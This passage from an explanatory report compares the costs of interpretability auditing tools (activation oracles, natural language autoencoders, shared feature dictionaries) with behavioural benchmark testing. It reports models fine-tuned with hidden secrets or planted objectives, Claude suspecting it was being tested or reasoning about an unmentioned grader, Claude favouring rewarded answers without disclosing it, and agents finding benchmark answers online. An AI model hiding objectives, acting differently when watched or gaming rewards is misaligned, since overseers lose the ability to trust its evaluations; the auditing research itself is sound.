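- The oracle answers questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone it should use, from the activations of a conversation.
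- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- It receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples for this task.

The full training set had about a million examples. With the total held at 400,000, replacing some question-answering examples with examples of the third task improved most results, so variety mattered as well as quantity.

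To ask a question, the auditor writes a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and the question itself. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖*

Dividing *v* by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the length of *h* gives it a strength the oracle can handle. The same formula therefore works for activations from a fine-tuned version, or for the difference between two versions, without recalibration.

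Training an oracle took 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the similar H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. At $2 an hour, that is $20 and $180, so the cost grew roughly in line with model size. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracles, without retraining them, on fine-tuned versions of the models.

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word the model gives hints about | 21% | 4% (best other interpretability method) |
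| Find a secret instruction the model is following | 59% | 52% (best other interpretability method) |
| Recall facts about fictional people, open-weight models | About 14% | About 5% (untrained copy of the model) |

The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the secrets did not appear in the text being analyzed. The oracle identified the secret word correctly five times as often as the next best interpretability method, but it was still wrong almost four times out of five. It also doesn't indicate which answers are guesses, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

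Oracles can save expert work. In another test, an AI agent had to work out what kind of harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, a model had learned to give. The oracle did as well as a specialised method that needed about 100 trial runs to tune. However, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and picked the better one using examples with known answers. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such examples. The choice of question matters because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%.

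Each of these versions had learned one narrow thing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that commercial fine-tuning changes a model in many more ways, so their results don't show that an oracle would still work afterward.

### Natural language autoencoders

The Anthropic explainer that produced the text about the rhyming rabbit is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations without needing a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, writes the descriptions, and another, the reconstructor, turns them back into activations.

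In the first of two training stages, Claude Opus 4.5 reads short passages and writes down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. After learning from these summaries, the verbaliser and reconstructor can explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped this stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

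In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation *h*, and each description *z* earns the reward

*r = −‖h − R(z)‖²*

where *R(z)* is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from the language it started with. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. This figure grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount.

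For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per processor-hour. If the computing time for an Activation Oracle grows in proportion to model size, one for this model would take about 35 processor-hours, a sixteenth as much.

Each NLA also covers only one layer. For the misaligned version of Haiku, the hidden motive sometimes appeared in the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model included individual habits but not the motive. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to examine may need several NLAs for one model.

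Each NLA reading produces about 500 tokens of text. To measure whether Claude suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random positions in each transcript instead of all of them, which saves money but can miss signs of suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA readings showed suspicion less often than Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 positions rarely included the relevant passage.

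Not everyone has to train their own NLA, because Neuronpedia offers free access to two from Anthropic, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would take more than five hours.

Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic also found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that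 researchers used NLAs again for Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

### Using an NLA on fine-tuned versions

Anthropic typically trains its NLAs from an early version of a Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say these NLAs seem to work on related versions too, but that they did not study this carefully.

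In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had published for four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They applied the autoencoders to lightly fine-tuned versions of those models without retraining them. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

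A good average could again hide a missing behaviour, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested a way around this. They ran the same prompt through both versions and gave the NLA the difference between their activations:

*Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)*

Subtraction removes what the two versions have in common, so the NLA describes what fine-tuning changed. For most of the models hiding a secret word, the description of Δ contained that word. The most useful positions came before the user's prompt, so the auditor did not need the fine-tuned model to write anything.

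The approach was weaker on models that had learned to give harmful advice. On those models, it beat a method without access to activations but did not beat the best specialised methods. The approach also requires the activations of both versions.

### Whether the explanations are true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. If the verbaliser mentions a particular king whenever a passage is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the king signals Korean history, even if the passage never mentions him.

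*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in an explanation separately instead of using the explanation's overall reconstruction score. This matters because an auditor may act on a single claim, such as "the model thinks this is a test".

An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows that an NLA can reconstruct well even when few of its claims are true. Researchers had Claude write false summaries for the first stage of training. The finished NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA trained on normal summaries. But another model rated only 0.7% of its claims about the text as accurate, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's accuracy had been 21% before the second stage, so training for reconstruction had made it less accurate.

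This was a small model with a small training set. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were accurate, but only 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details were. Its rate of false claims barely changed as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not force explanations to be true. They treat explanations as hypotheses, give more weight to themes that recur at several positions, and look for confirmation by other methods. They also found some evidence that the explanations reflect information the model uses. In one experiment, they asked Claude for an odd number in a prompt that also contained a formula rewarding even ones. Claude gave even numbers and did not mention the reward. When the researchers used the method from the rabbit example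 to change "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, Claude gave odd numbers more often. But the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a weakness in the training reward. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, and another fits a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so both descriptions get the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead train the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. In their tests on three model families, this kept the explanations as useful as before and slowed the growth of false claims.

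Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy to NLA training. In a short final round, another model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the reward throughout training instead made the explanations vague. The method also works only for claims that can be checked against the text, whereas auditors mostly want to know about the model's unspoken reasoning.

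Their other tests support both sides. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's native language or a book's period from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself, so the explanations contained information missing from the model's direct answers. But scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a maths answer rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. The critics are therefore right that a reconstruction score cannot establish that an explanation is correct. An NLA can suggest where an auditor should look, but an audit finding also needs other evidence.

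### Which costs move from building to use

The builder of an SAE pays to label every feature in advance, including many that no auditor will ever look up, whereas an explainer writes a description only when someone asks for one. If generated text costs $1 per million tokens, reading a 10,000-token transcript in full with an NLA costs $5. Reading 230 such transcripts costs as much as the second stage of training for Gemma 3 27B.

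Bazzani and Mossing reduced this cost by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and reading the average. With a window of 64 tokens per reading, the same transcript needs 157 readings instead of 10,000 and costs about 8 cents. Whether this works depends on what the auditor is looking for. Signs that a model had invented a fact became easier to find as the window widened, until the window was longer than the invented passage. Wider windows made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mostly at one position.

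With an explainer, checking also happens when the tool is used rather than when it is built. A team can check an SAE's labels once and share the results with everyone who uses the dictionary. An explainer generates new claims at every reading, so each important claim needs its own check. Checking one finding about Opus 4.6 meant using a separate tool to trace the computation behind a single wrong report. This work takes expert time, and reusing the explainer on another version of the model doesn't reduce it.

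The tool still has to be tested on each version, and sometimes the tests themselves need replacing. Bazzani and Mossing's test with writers and books works because Qwen3-8B cannot reliably report these things from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 is much better at this, so the same test would reveal little about an NLA built for it. Someone would have to find facts that Opus 4.8 registers but can't report, which become harder to find as models improve. For an open-weight model with thousands of variants, even an explainer that needs no retraining could still require a lot of testing before people can trust it.

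## Reusing tools across unrelated models

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's parameters, which helps explain why tools built for the base model often still work on it. Models from different laboratories have no such connection. If a tool built for one of them also worked on the others, the whole field could share the fixed cost of building it. In 2026, three research teams tested whether tools carry over in this way, each with a different design.

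### Why separately trained models might share structure

Language models learn from similar text, and predicting it well requires tracking the same things, such as the topic or the language. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models trained on similar data therefore represent it in related ways. Researchers disagree about how similar these representations are. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents many concepts as directions, which are patterns of activations that grow stronger as the concept becomes more prominent.

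If both hypotheses were exactly true, the activations of models A and B for the same text would be

*h_A = Σ sᵢaᵢ* and *h_B = Σ sᵢbᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the strength of concept *i*, which is the same in both models, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the patterns that represent it in each model. A matrix that turned every *aᵢ* into *bᵢ* would translate one model's activations into the other's. Real models probably have more concepts than activations per token, so such a matrix may work only approximately.

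Without a translation between them, different models' activations barely match. Ognev and colleagues compared four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They paired each activation in one model with the most similar one in another, and the median correlation was 0.14. For features from separately trained SAEs, it was 0.45. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds reached only 0.77, so part of the mismatch comes from the SAEs rather than the models. This is a reason to train one dictionary of features on several models together instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards.

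### Different widths, tokenizers and scales

Three of these four models produce 2,048 numbers per token, and Gemma produces 1,152. A rectangular matrix can convert between the two sizes, although converting to the smaller one may lose information.

The models also split text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues' software moves through the text in small windows, extending each one until every model's tokens cover the same characters. It then takes each model's activations at its last token in the window. On English web text, 93% of windows needed only one token per model, and over 99.9% of passages aligned completely. Seven of the nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, because some tokenizers split a single character of these scripts into several tokens. Failures are likely to be more common in audits of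 text in such languages.

The last obstacle is that typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about 1,000 between these models. If a shared dictionary simply added up the feature strengths from all four models, Gemma would contribute 93% of the total, and the other three would have almost no influence on which features are active.

### SharedSAE: one list of features

SharedSAE, the design by Ognev and colleagues, gives each model its own encoder and decoder for a common list of 32,768 features. For each window of text, the encoder of model *m* computes a list of feature strengths *a_m*. The software divides each list by its overall size, so that every model counts equally, and adds them up:

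*score = Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖*

The 128 features with the highest scores are active for all the models. Each model's decoder must then rebuild that model's activations from the model's own feature strengths, and also from those of every other model. This pushes each feature to stand for the same thing in every model. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are active, so that an auditor can later use the dictionary without running the other models.

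The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the four models' activations, compared with 83.1% for dedicated SAEs, so sharing kept 96.6% of their performance.

To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the feature list, its labels and the original encoders and decoders, then run the new model on the same text and train only its own encoder and decoder. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it afterwards. The new encoder and decoder explained about 98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE, but the dedicated SAEs in this comparison were weaker ones that explained only about 80% of the variance. Compared with the stronger SAEs behind the 96.6% figure, they explained about 95% as much.

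The new encoder and decoder have about as many parameters as a dedicated SAE, so the models share the list of features and their labels but not the weights. However, training takes 8 passes through the data instead of up to 64.

### Reference feature atlases: reading through other models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a dictionary of 65,536 features on four reference models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. A single encoder takes the activations of all four models together and produces one list of feature strengths, *z*. Each model has its own decoder.

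To attach a new model, an auditor runs it and the panel on the same text and fits a matrix *D* that predicts the new model's activations *h* from *z*. This is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and Wu and Che used only 52,622 matched tokens for it. The result splits the new model's activations into two parts:

*h = Dz + r*

*Dz* is the part that the panel's features can account for, and *r* is the remainder.

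The new model has no encoder of its own, so the feature strengths in *z* depend only on how the reference models process the text. If only the new model represents a prompt as a test, *z* will not show it. The auditor has to run all four reference models on every text, in addition to the new one.

Anything specific to the new model ends up in the remainder *r*. Wu and Che train a smaller SAE on *r* for each new model, and someone has to interpret that SAE's features from scratch.

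Wu and Che tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned to pursue one planted objective: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemaic astronomy or advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The panel used to examine each version included neither Mistral nor Qwen. They trained the remainder's SAE on transcripts with and without the objective, then ranked its features by how much more active they were when the objective was present. A feature for the planted objective came first in every run. For Mistral, such a feature ranked 12th on average with an SAE trained on the model alone, and 9th with a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and Llama. Suppressing the top six remainder features while the model was writing removed the objective completely, though Wu and Che warn that this can also make answers generic.

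This shows that the method can locate a behaviour the auditor already knows how to trigger, since the ranking needs transcripts with and without that behaviour. The comparison may also favour the atlas, because the remainder's SAE learned from transcripts full of the planted objective, while the SAE for Mistral alone learned from 400 million tokens of presumably mostly ordinary text.

Whether a feature counts as peculiar depends on the reference models in the panel. In the ordinary version of Qwen, Wu and Che found remainder features linked to framing social issues in terms of law and order. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers with this framing from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che note that these features might not have appeared in the remainder if the panel had included models more closely related to Qwen. A flaw shared by all the reference models would look normal.

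### Universal Activation Bus: a common space for many tools

Kim and colleagues share a space of activations across models instead of a dictionary. Their Universal Activation Bus first rescales a model's activations so that their statistics resemble those of other models. A linear map then turns the activations into 3,072 numbers, and a small network common to all models converts these into their final form in the shared space. Similar steps in reverse convert them back into the model's own activations.

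Kim and colleagues trained the Bus on four source models so that activations can be mapped into it and back with little change, and so that different models' activations for the same text are close together in it. They then froze the Bus. To attach a new model, they fit its rescaling and its two linear maps so that its activations for each text are close to the average of the source models' activations.

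This takes little data. With 3,000 matched positions, the activations of the new model, OLMo-2-7B, identified the right text among 3,600 candidates 88% to 90% of the time. With 10,000 positions, they did so 99.6% of the time, and more data hardly helped. Preserving everything in the activations is harder. After a round trip through the shared space, 70% of the variance in OLMo's activations remained with 10,000 positions, and 73% with 100,000.

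Probes fitted on the source models worked on OLMo without changes. Across nine properties, they scored a text with the property higher than a text without it 96% of the time on average, about as often as probes fitted separately for each source model. The rate was lowest for social bias, at 85%, compared with at least 95% on the source models.

Kim and colleagues also reused an explainer, the natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. They converted other models' activations into Qwen's format and used the explainer to describe them. A simple classifier then predicted from each description which of nine kinds of text the model had been given. It was right 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself, 88% to 94% for the source models and 85% for OLMo. Almost all of OLMo's drop in accuracy came from one category, film reviews with positive or negative sentiment, where the classifier was right only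 6% of the time.

Nine broad categories make an easy test, and a classifier that used the original texts got 80% right, so the result does not show that a borrowed explainer can reveal what the text does not. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues converted a Llama activation into Qwen's format and inserted it into Qwen. When Qwen's remaining layers continued a sentence about which model was speaking, the output was Qwen. This does not prove that the conversion erases what is specific to Llama, because Qwen had processed the rest of the sentence itself. But an auditor looking for something peculiar to one model would have to rule out such a loss.

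| | SharedSAE | Reference atlas | Universal Activation Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Feature list, labels, original encoders and decoders | Panel's encoder, decoders and labels | Shared space, source models' maps, all tools |
| Fitted for a new model | Encoder and decoder | Decoder, plus an SAE for the remainder | Rescaling and two linear maps |
| Needs new labels | No | Yes, for the remainder | No |
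| Models that run in an audit | The new one | The new one and four others | The new one |
| Model sizes tested | 1–2 billion | 7–9 billion | 1–15 billion |

### Borrowing from a model in the same family

A less ambitious approach is to move tools between a small and a large model from the same developer. Model stitching fits a linear map, plus a constant, from one model's activations to another's. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps in both directions and used them to convert the small model's SAE for use on the large model. The converted SAE maps the large model's activations into the small model's space, applies the original SAE there and maps the result back. Because both maps are linear, they can be multiplied into the SAE's matrices.

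The converted SAEs were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model, partly because they can detect only what fits into the small model's narrower space. They were more useful as a starting point for training. For a pair of Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, training that started from the converted SAE needed 30% to 50% less compute to explain about 90% of the variance. This saving accounts for the compute used to fit the map, but not for running the models to collect activations, which took most of the compute for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary.

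*SAEVerbalizer* applies the same idea to labelling. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 3 27B to label SAE features directly, then fitted linear adapters so that it could also label features from the 1B and 4B models. Fitting the adapters required only unlabelled text, which was simple to align because all three models use the same tokenizer. The adapted labeller matched the reference labels about as often as labellers trained on the smaller models themselves, though all of them disagreed with the reference for most features. Agreement on the 1B model was 18% for both methods, and on the 4B model it was 33% for the adapted labeller and 38% for the one trained on that model.

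### Which models are compatible

Kim and colleagues' screening gave each candidate model an all-or-nothing result, and five of the nine failed: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference model gave the same split.

The other teams had some success with these models or close relatives. Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma-3-1B, and Wu and Che attached Mistral-7B itself. The studies used different layers, and SharedSAE trains a much larger connector than the linear map in the screening, so the sharp divide may come partly from the screening test. But the quality of fit can vary widely among models described as attached. The atlas explained only 41% of the variance in Mistral's activations, compared with 47% to 68% for the models in its panel.

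An auditor can check whether an existing model is compatible using only a linear regression on 40,000 matched positions, with no labels.

### Labels and effects

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that labels carry over. Ognev and colleagues gave each shared feature one label and tested how clearly it separated text that activates the feature from text that does not. Only 10.6% of the labels passed the 0.9 threshold when tested on each model. The rate for dedicated SAEs was 4% to 10%, so sharing does not explain the low pass rate. When a label was clear for at least one model, its clarity averaged 0.85 across all four, so the few good labels mostly transferred.

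SAEVerbalizer reports a similar share from a manual inspection of 200 random features in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. Only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. If about nine labels in ten are unclear or wrong, reusing a dictionary spreads the problems caused by bad labels as well as the benefits of good ones.

A feature can also respond to the same text in two models but affect their behaviour differently. Ognev and colleagues scored features on how well they capture a pattern in the input and how strongly they influence the output. The average correlations between models were 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. Squaring these shows that one model's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's. Shared features are therefore more reliable for describing a model's input than for predicting its behaviour.

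Some features did influence new models as expected. When Wu and Che strengthened ten features linked to refusal, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. An auditor who wants to rely on an effect would still have to test it on each model, which is a per-model cost.

The Bus shows a similar loss of fidelity. When Kim and colleagues replaced a model's activations with reconstructions from their shared SAE, the model's prediction error rose two to six times as much as with an SAE of its own. They also report that the shared SAE keeps 94% to 99% of the dedicated SAE's usefulness, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale.

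### Models are best explained by themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of explainer model matters. They fine-tuned several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, then compared the descriptions with existing labels. They also tested the explainers on ordinary activations, which were not part of the training, by measuring how well each description predicted where a pattern would be active.

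| Explainer | Agreement with labels (0–100) | Ordinary activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74 | 34 |

Closely related models did about as well as the model itself, which fits the earlier results on fine-tuned versions. Qwen was only slightly worse on SAE features but much worse on ordinary activations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worst until Li and colleagues fitted a map from the small model's activations to the larger model's.

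The improvement from alignment is encouraging for designs like the Bus because it suggests that part of the problem is translation, but alignment did not close the gap. An unrelated explainer also needed more training examples. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, and Qwen reached 35%. Li and colleagues found the same advantage when they studied Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the result of changing its own activations 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama.

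For an auditor, sharing an explainer across unrelated models therefore means accepting less accurate explanations or paying for more training.

### The break-even number with real figures

Wu and Che used 150 million tokens to train the atlas, 400 million to train a separate SAE, and 52,622 to attach a model to the atlas. The break-even number is 150 / (400 − 0.05), or about 0.4, so the atlas would take fewer training tokens than separate SAEs from the first new model.

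This comparison flatters the atlas, because each of its tokens has to pass through four models. The dictionaries also differed in size, since the atlas had 65,536 features and the separate SAE only 4,096. A fairer estimate needs several assumptions:

- Both dictionaries have 65,536 features, and every training token is new.
- Compute follows the earlier rules of thumb, at the same price of $2 an hour.
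- Writing and checking labels costs the same as with Llama in the earlier estimates.
- Each new model needs a dictionary of 8,192 features for its remainder, with new labels.
- *N* counts only newly attached models and not the panel.

| | Shared tool (*F*) | Separate tool (*b*) | Attaching (*a*) | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | $63 | $39 | Under $1 | 1.6 |
| With labels, 1,000 shared labels rechecked | $905 | $881 | $118 | 1.2 |
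| With labels, half of them rechecked | $905 | $881 | $520 | 2.5 |
| With labels, all of them rechecked | $905 | $881 | $934 | None |

The atlas becomes the cheaper option by the second or third new model if an auditor can trust most of its labels without rechecking them. If the auditor has to recheck more than about 94% of the labels, the atlas never becomes cheaper. The share of labels that need rechecking affects the result much more than the training budget does.

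The table leaves out the cost of running the panel during audits. At the same prices, this adds about 36 cents per million tokens, so reading about 110 million tokens would use up the saving in compute for one model.

SharedSAE avoids this extra cost but saves less on training. Its training took 62 passes through the data at about 11 minutes each, or 680 minutes on one processor. (Ognev and colleagues give a total of about four hours, which seems to cover only the last 22 passes.) Attaching one of the four original models took about 47 minutes. The shared run already covers four models, so the formula becomes

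*N = (F − 4a) / (b − a)*

If a dedicated SAE takes a quarter as long as the shared run, or 170 minutes, the break-even number is 4, and sharing saves time from the fifth model on. But the shared run also reconstructs each model's activations from the other models' features, which a dedicated SAE doesn't do. Judging by the number of operations, a dedicated SAE would take only about a tenth as long, or 70 minutes, which raises the break-even number to about 21. As with the atlas, the labels are the stronger reason to share.

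Reusing a probe from another model saves almost nothing. Kim and colleagues' 200 labelled training texts per property can be used with any model, so a new probe requires only running those texts through the model and fitting a small classifier. Reusing an explainer saves more. If the cost of an NLA grows in proportion to model size, the estimate for Gemma 3 27B implies that the second stage of training would cost about $300 for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, Li and colleagues' results suggest that reuse also reduces accuracy most for explainers.

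These sums are small because the models are small and each estimate covers a single layer. In the table, an atlas saves at most about $760 per attached model, and the cost of a few hours of expert work could cancel that out. Sharing would save much more for a suite like Gemma Scope, which has hundreds of dictionaries, but only if the transfer worked at every layer.

### New architectures and larger models

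Ognev and colleagues used Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid model, to test whether a change of architecture would make a shared tool useless. Three quarters of the model's blocks use linear attention, a way of combining information from different tokens that takes less compute and that none of the four original models used. Once the model was attached to the frozen dictionary, the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's own SAE. This worked only because the new model alone determined the active features in half of the training steps. In a run where the original models always determined them, the figure was 43% when the new model was used alone.

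This is encouraging for the lifespan of a shared tool, but the evidence comes from one small model whose developer also made one of the four original models, so ancestry may matter more than architecture. When Wu and Che included Qwen2.5-7B in their panel, the atlas left 53% of the variance in its activations unexplained. When they left it out and attached it later, 73% was unexplained, and replacing its activations with the reconstruction distorted its predictions about seven times as much as when it was included. Adding the missing model to the panel means training a new atlas, whose features do not correspond to the old ones, so the owner has to pay for labels again.

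A tool built around small models may also lose some of what a larger model represents. When Chen and colleagues translated Gemma 2 9B's activations into the 2B model's space and back, the 9B model's prediction error rose by 13%. The same round trip in the other direction raised the 2B model's error by less than 1%. The Bus has a similar limit, since its shared space has a fixed size. Qwen3-14B, the largest model that Kim and colleagues attached, kept only 59% of the variance in its activations after a round trip. Model size alone does not explain this loss, because Falcon3-10B kept 97%.

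These experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, so we cannot simply scale up the break-even figures. A separate tool for a frontier model would cost far more, which makes sharing more attractive. But the remainder that needs its own dictionary and labels might also be much larger, and we cannot infer its size from a 7-billion-parameter model. To measure it, a developer could run its own model and a panel of open-weight models on the same public text, fit the connector and publish how much variance the panel's features explain. This would not require developers to exchange parameters. A low figure would mean that most of the interpretation still has to be done for that model alone.

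## The cost of testing each model by its behaviour

Behavioural evaluations measure only what a model does, so the same tasks work on any model and nobody has to fit a connector. The expense is in running the evaluations, because every new model has to do all the tasks.

### What testers pay for once

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Someone has to write the tasks, decide what counts as success and build the software that runs them. Building the software takes a lot of work when the benchmark tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and that their shared software reduced this to hours. The shared software still needs maintenance. For example, OpenAI removed a setting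 that several of the team's agents relied on, and some providers switched to a different model under the same name without notice.

Some benchmarks also need a human baseline, which measures how well people do on the same tasks. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), its baseline is 71 attempts by experts. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Running a model through the tasks once costs only $140 to $840 in processor time. The baseline is reused for every later model, so over 100 models it would add $570 to the cost of each.

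Security tests can have much higher fixed costs. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Information about ten flaws would cost up to a million dollars before any model took the test.

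Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in an evaluation by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). A score that high leaves little room to tell better models apart, and the company's index now uses version 4.0. Agents can also find a benchmark's answers online, and Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this.

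### What testers pay for every model

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was $1.84 per attempt, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. A pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average. A pass through Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, averaged over $450. The team estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, and left that test out.

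*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the cost of running a typical agent on the leaderboard's main benchmarks at a median of roughly $800. For the seven benchmarks with listed prices, the median costs add up to $790 and the most expensive runs on each add up to $7,630.

Part of this spread comes from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold solved 42% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another solved 40% for $1,577. A more expensive test is therefore not necessarily more thorough.

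Newer models cost more to test. In June 2026, Shi, Sun and colleagues (*EarlyEval*, 2026) collected the cost of one pass through five software and research benchmarks, all with the same scaffold.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
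| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| Total | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 | 1,736 |

The amount of reasoning a tester allows matters as much as the choice of model. In Artificial Analysis's September tests, Fable 5.1 generated 13.1 million tokens at its lowest effort setting and 143.7 million at its highest. At $50 per million tokens, the output alone cost about $655 at the lowest setting and $7,200 at the highest. The score was 58 at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest, so a tester who uses the lowest setting to save money may underestimate the model.

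A single run is also a weak measurement, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark where performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every test eight times would have raised the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' study from $40,000 to about $320,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a compromise in which some tests run once and others three or five times, for a total of 6,252 attempts at 5,156 tasks per model.

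Grading the results adds to the cost. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers, and each evaluation with OpenAI's o1 as the agent cost about $8,000 before grading. Grading cost $1,320 with a small model as the judge. With o1 as the judge, it would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent.

A score also may not show what an agent did to get it. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found that one scaffold's examples included actual benchmark tasks, but only after paying for the runs, which they had to discard.

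### Why cheaper tokens have not cut the bill

The cost of a test is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. If the price falls to a tenth but the model uses 100 times as many tokens, the test costs ten times as much.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used data from April 2024 to November 2025 to measure how the price of running models changed on three benchmarks, which covered science questions, mathematics and software bugs. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also stresses how fast the cost of a given level of capability falls. But developers have to test their newest models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

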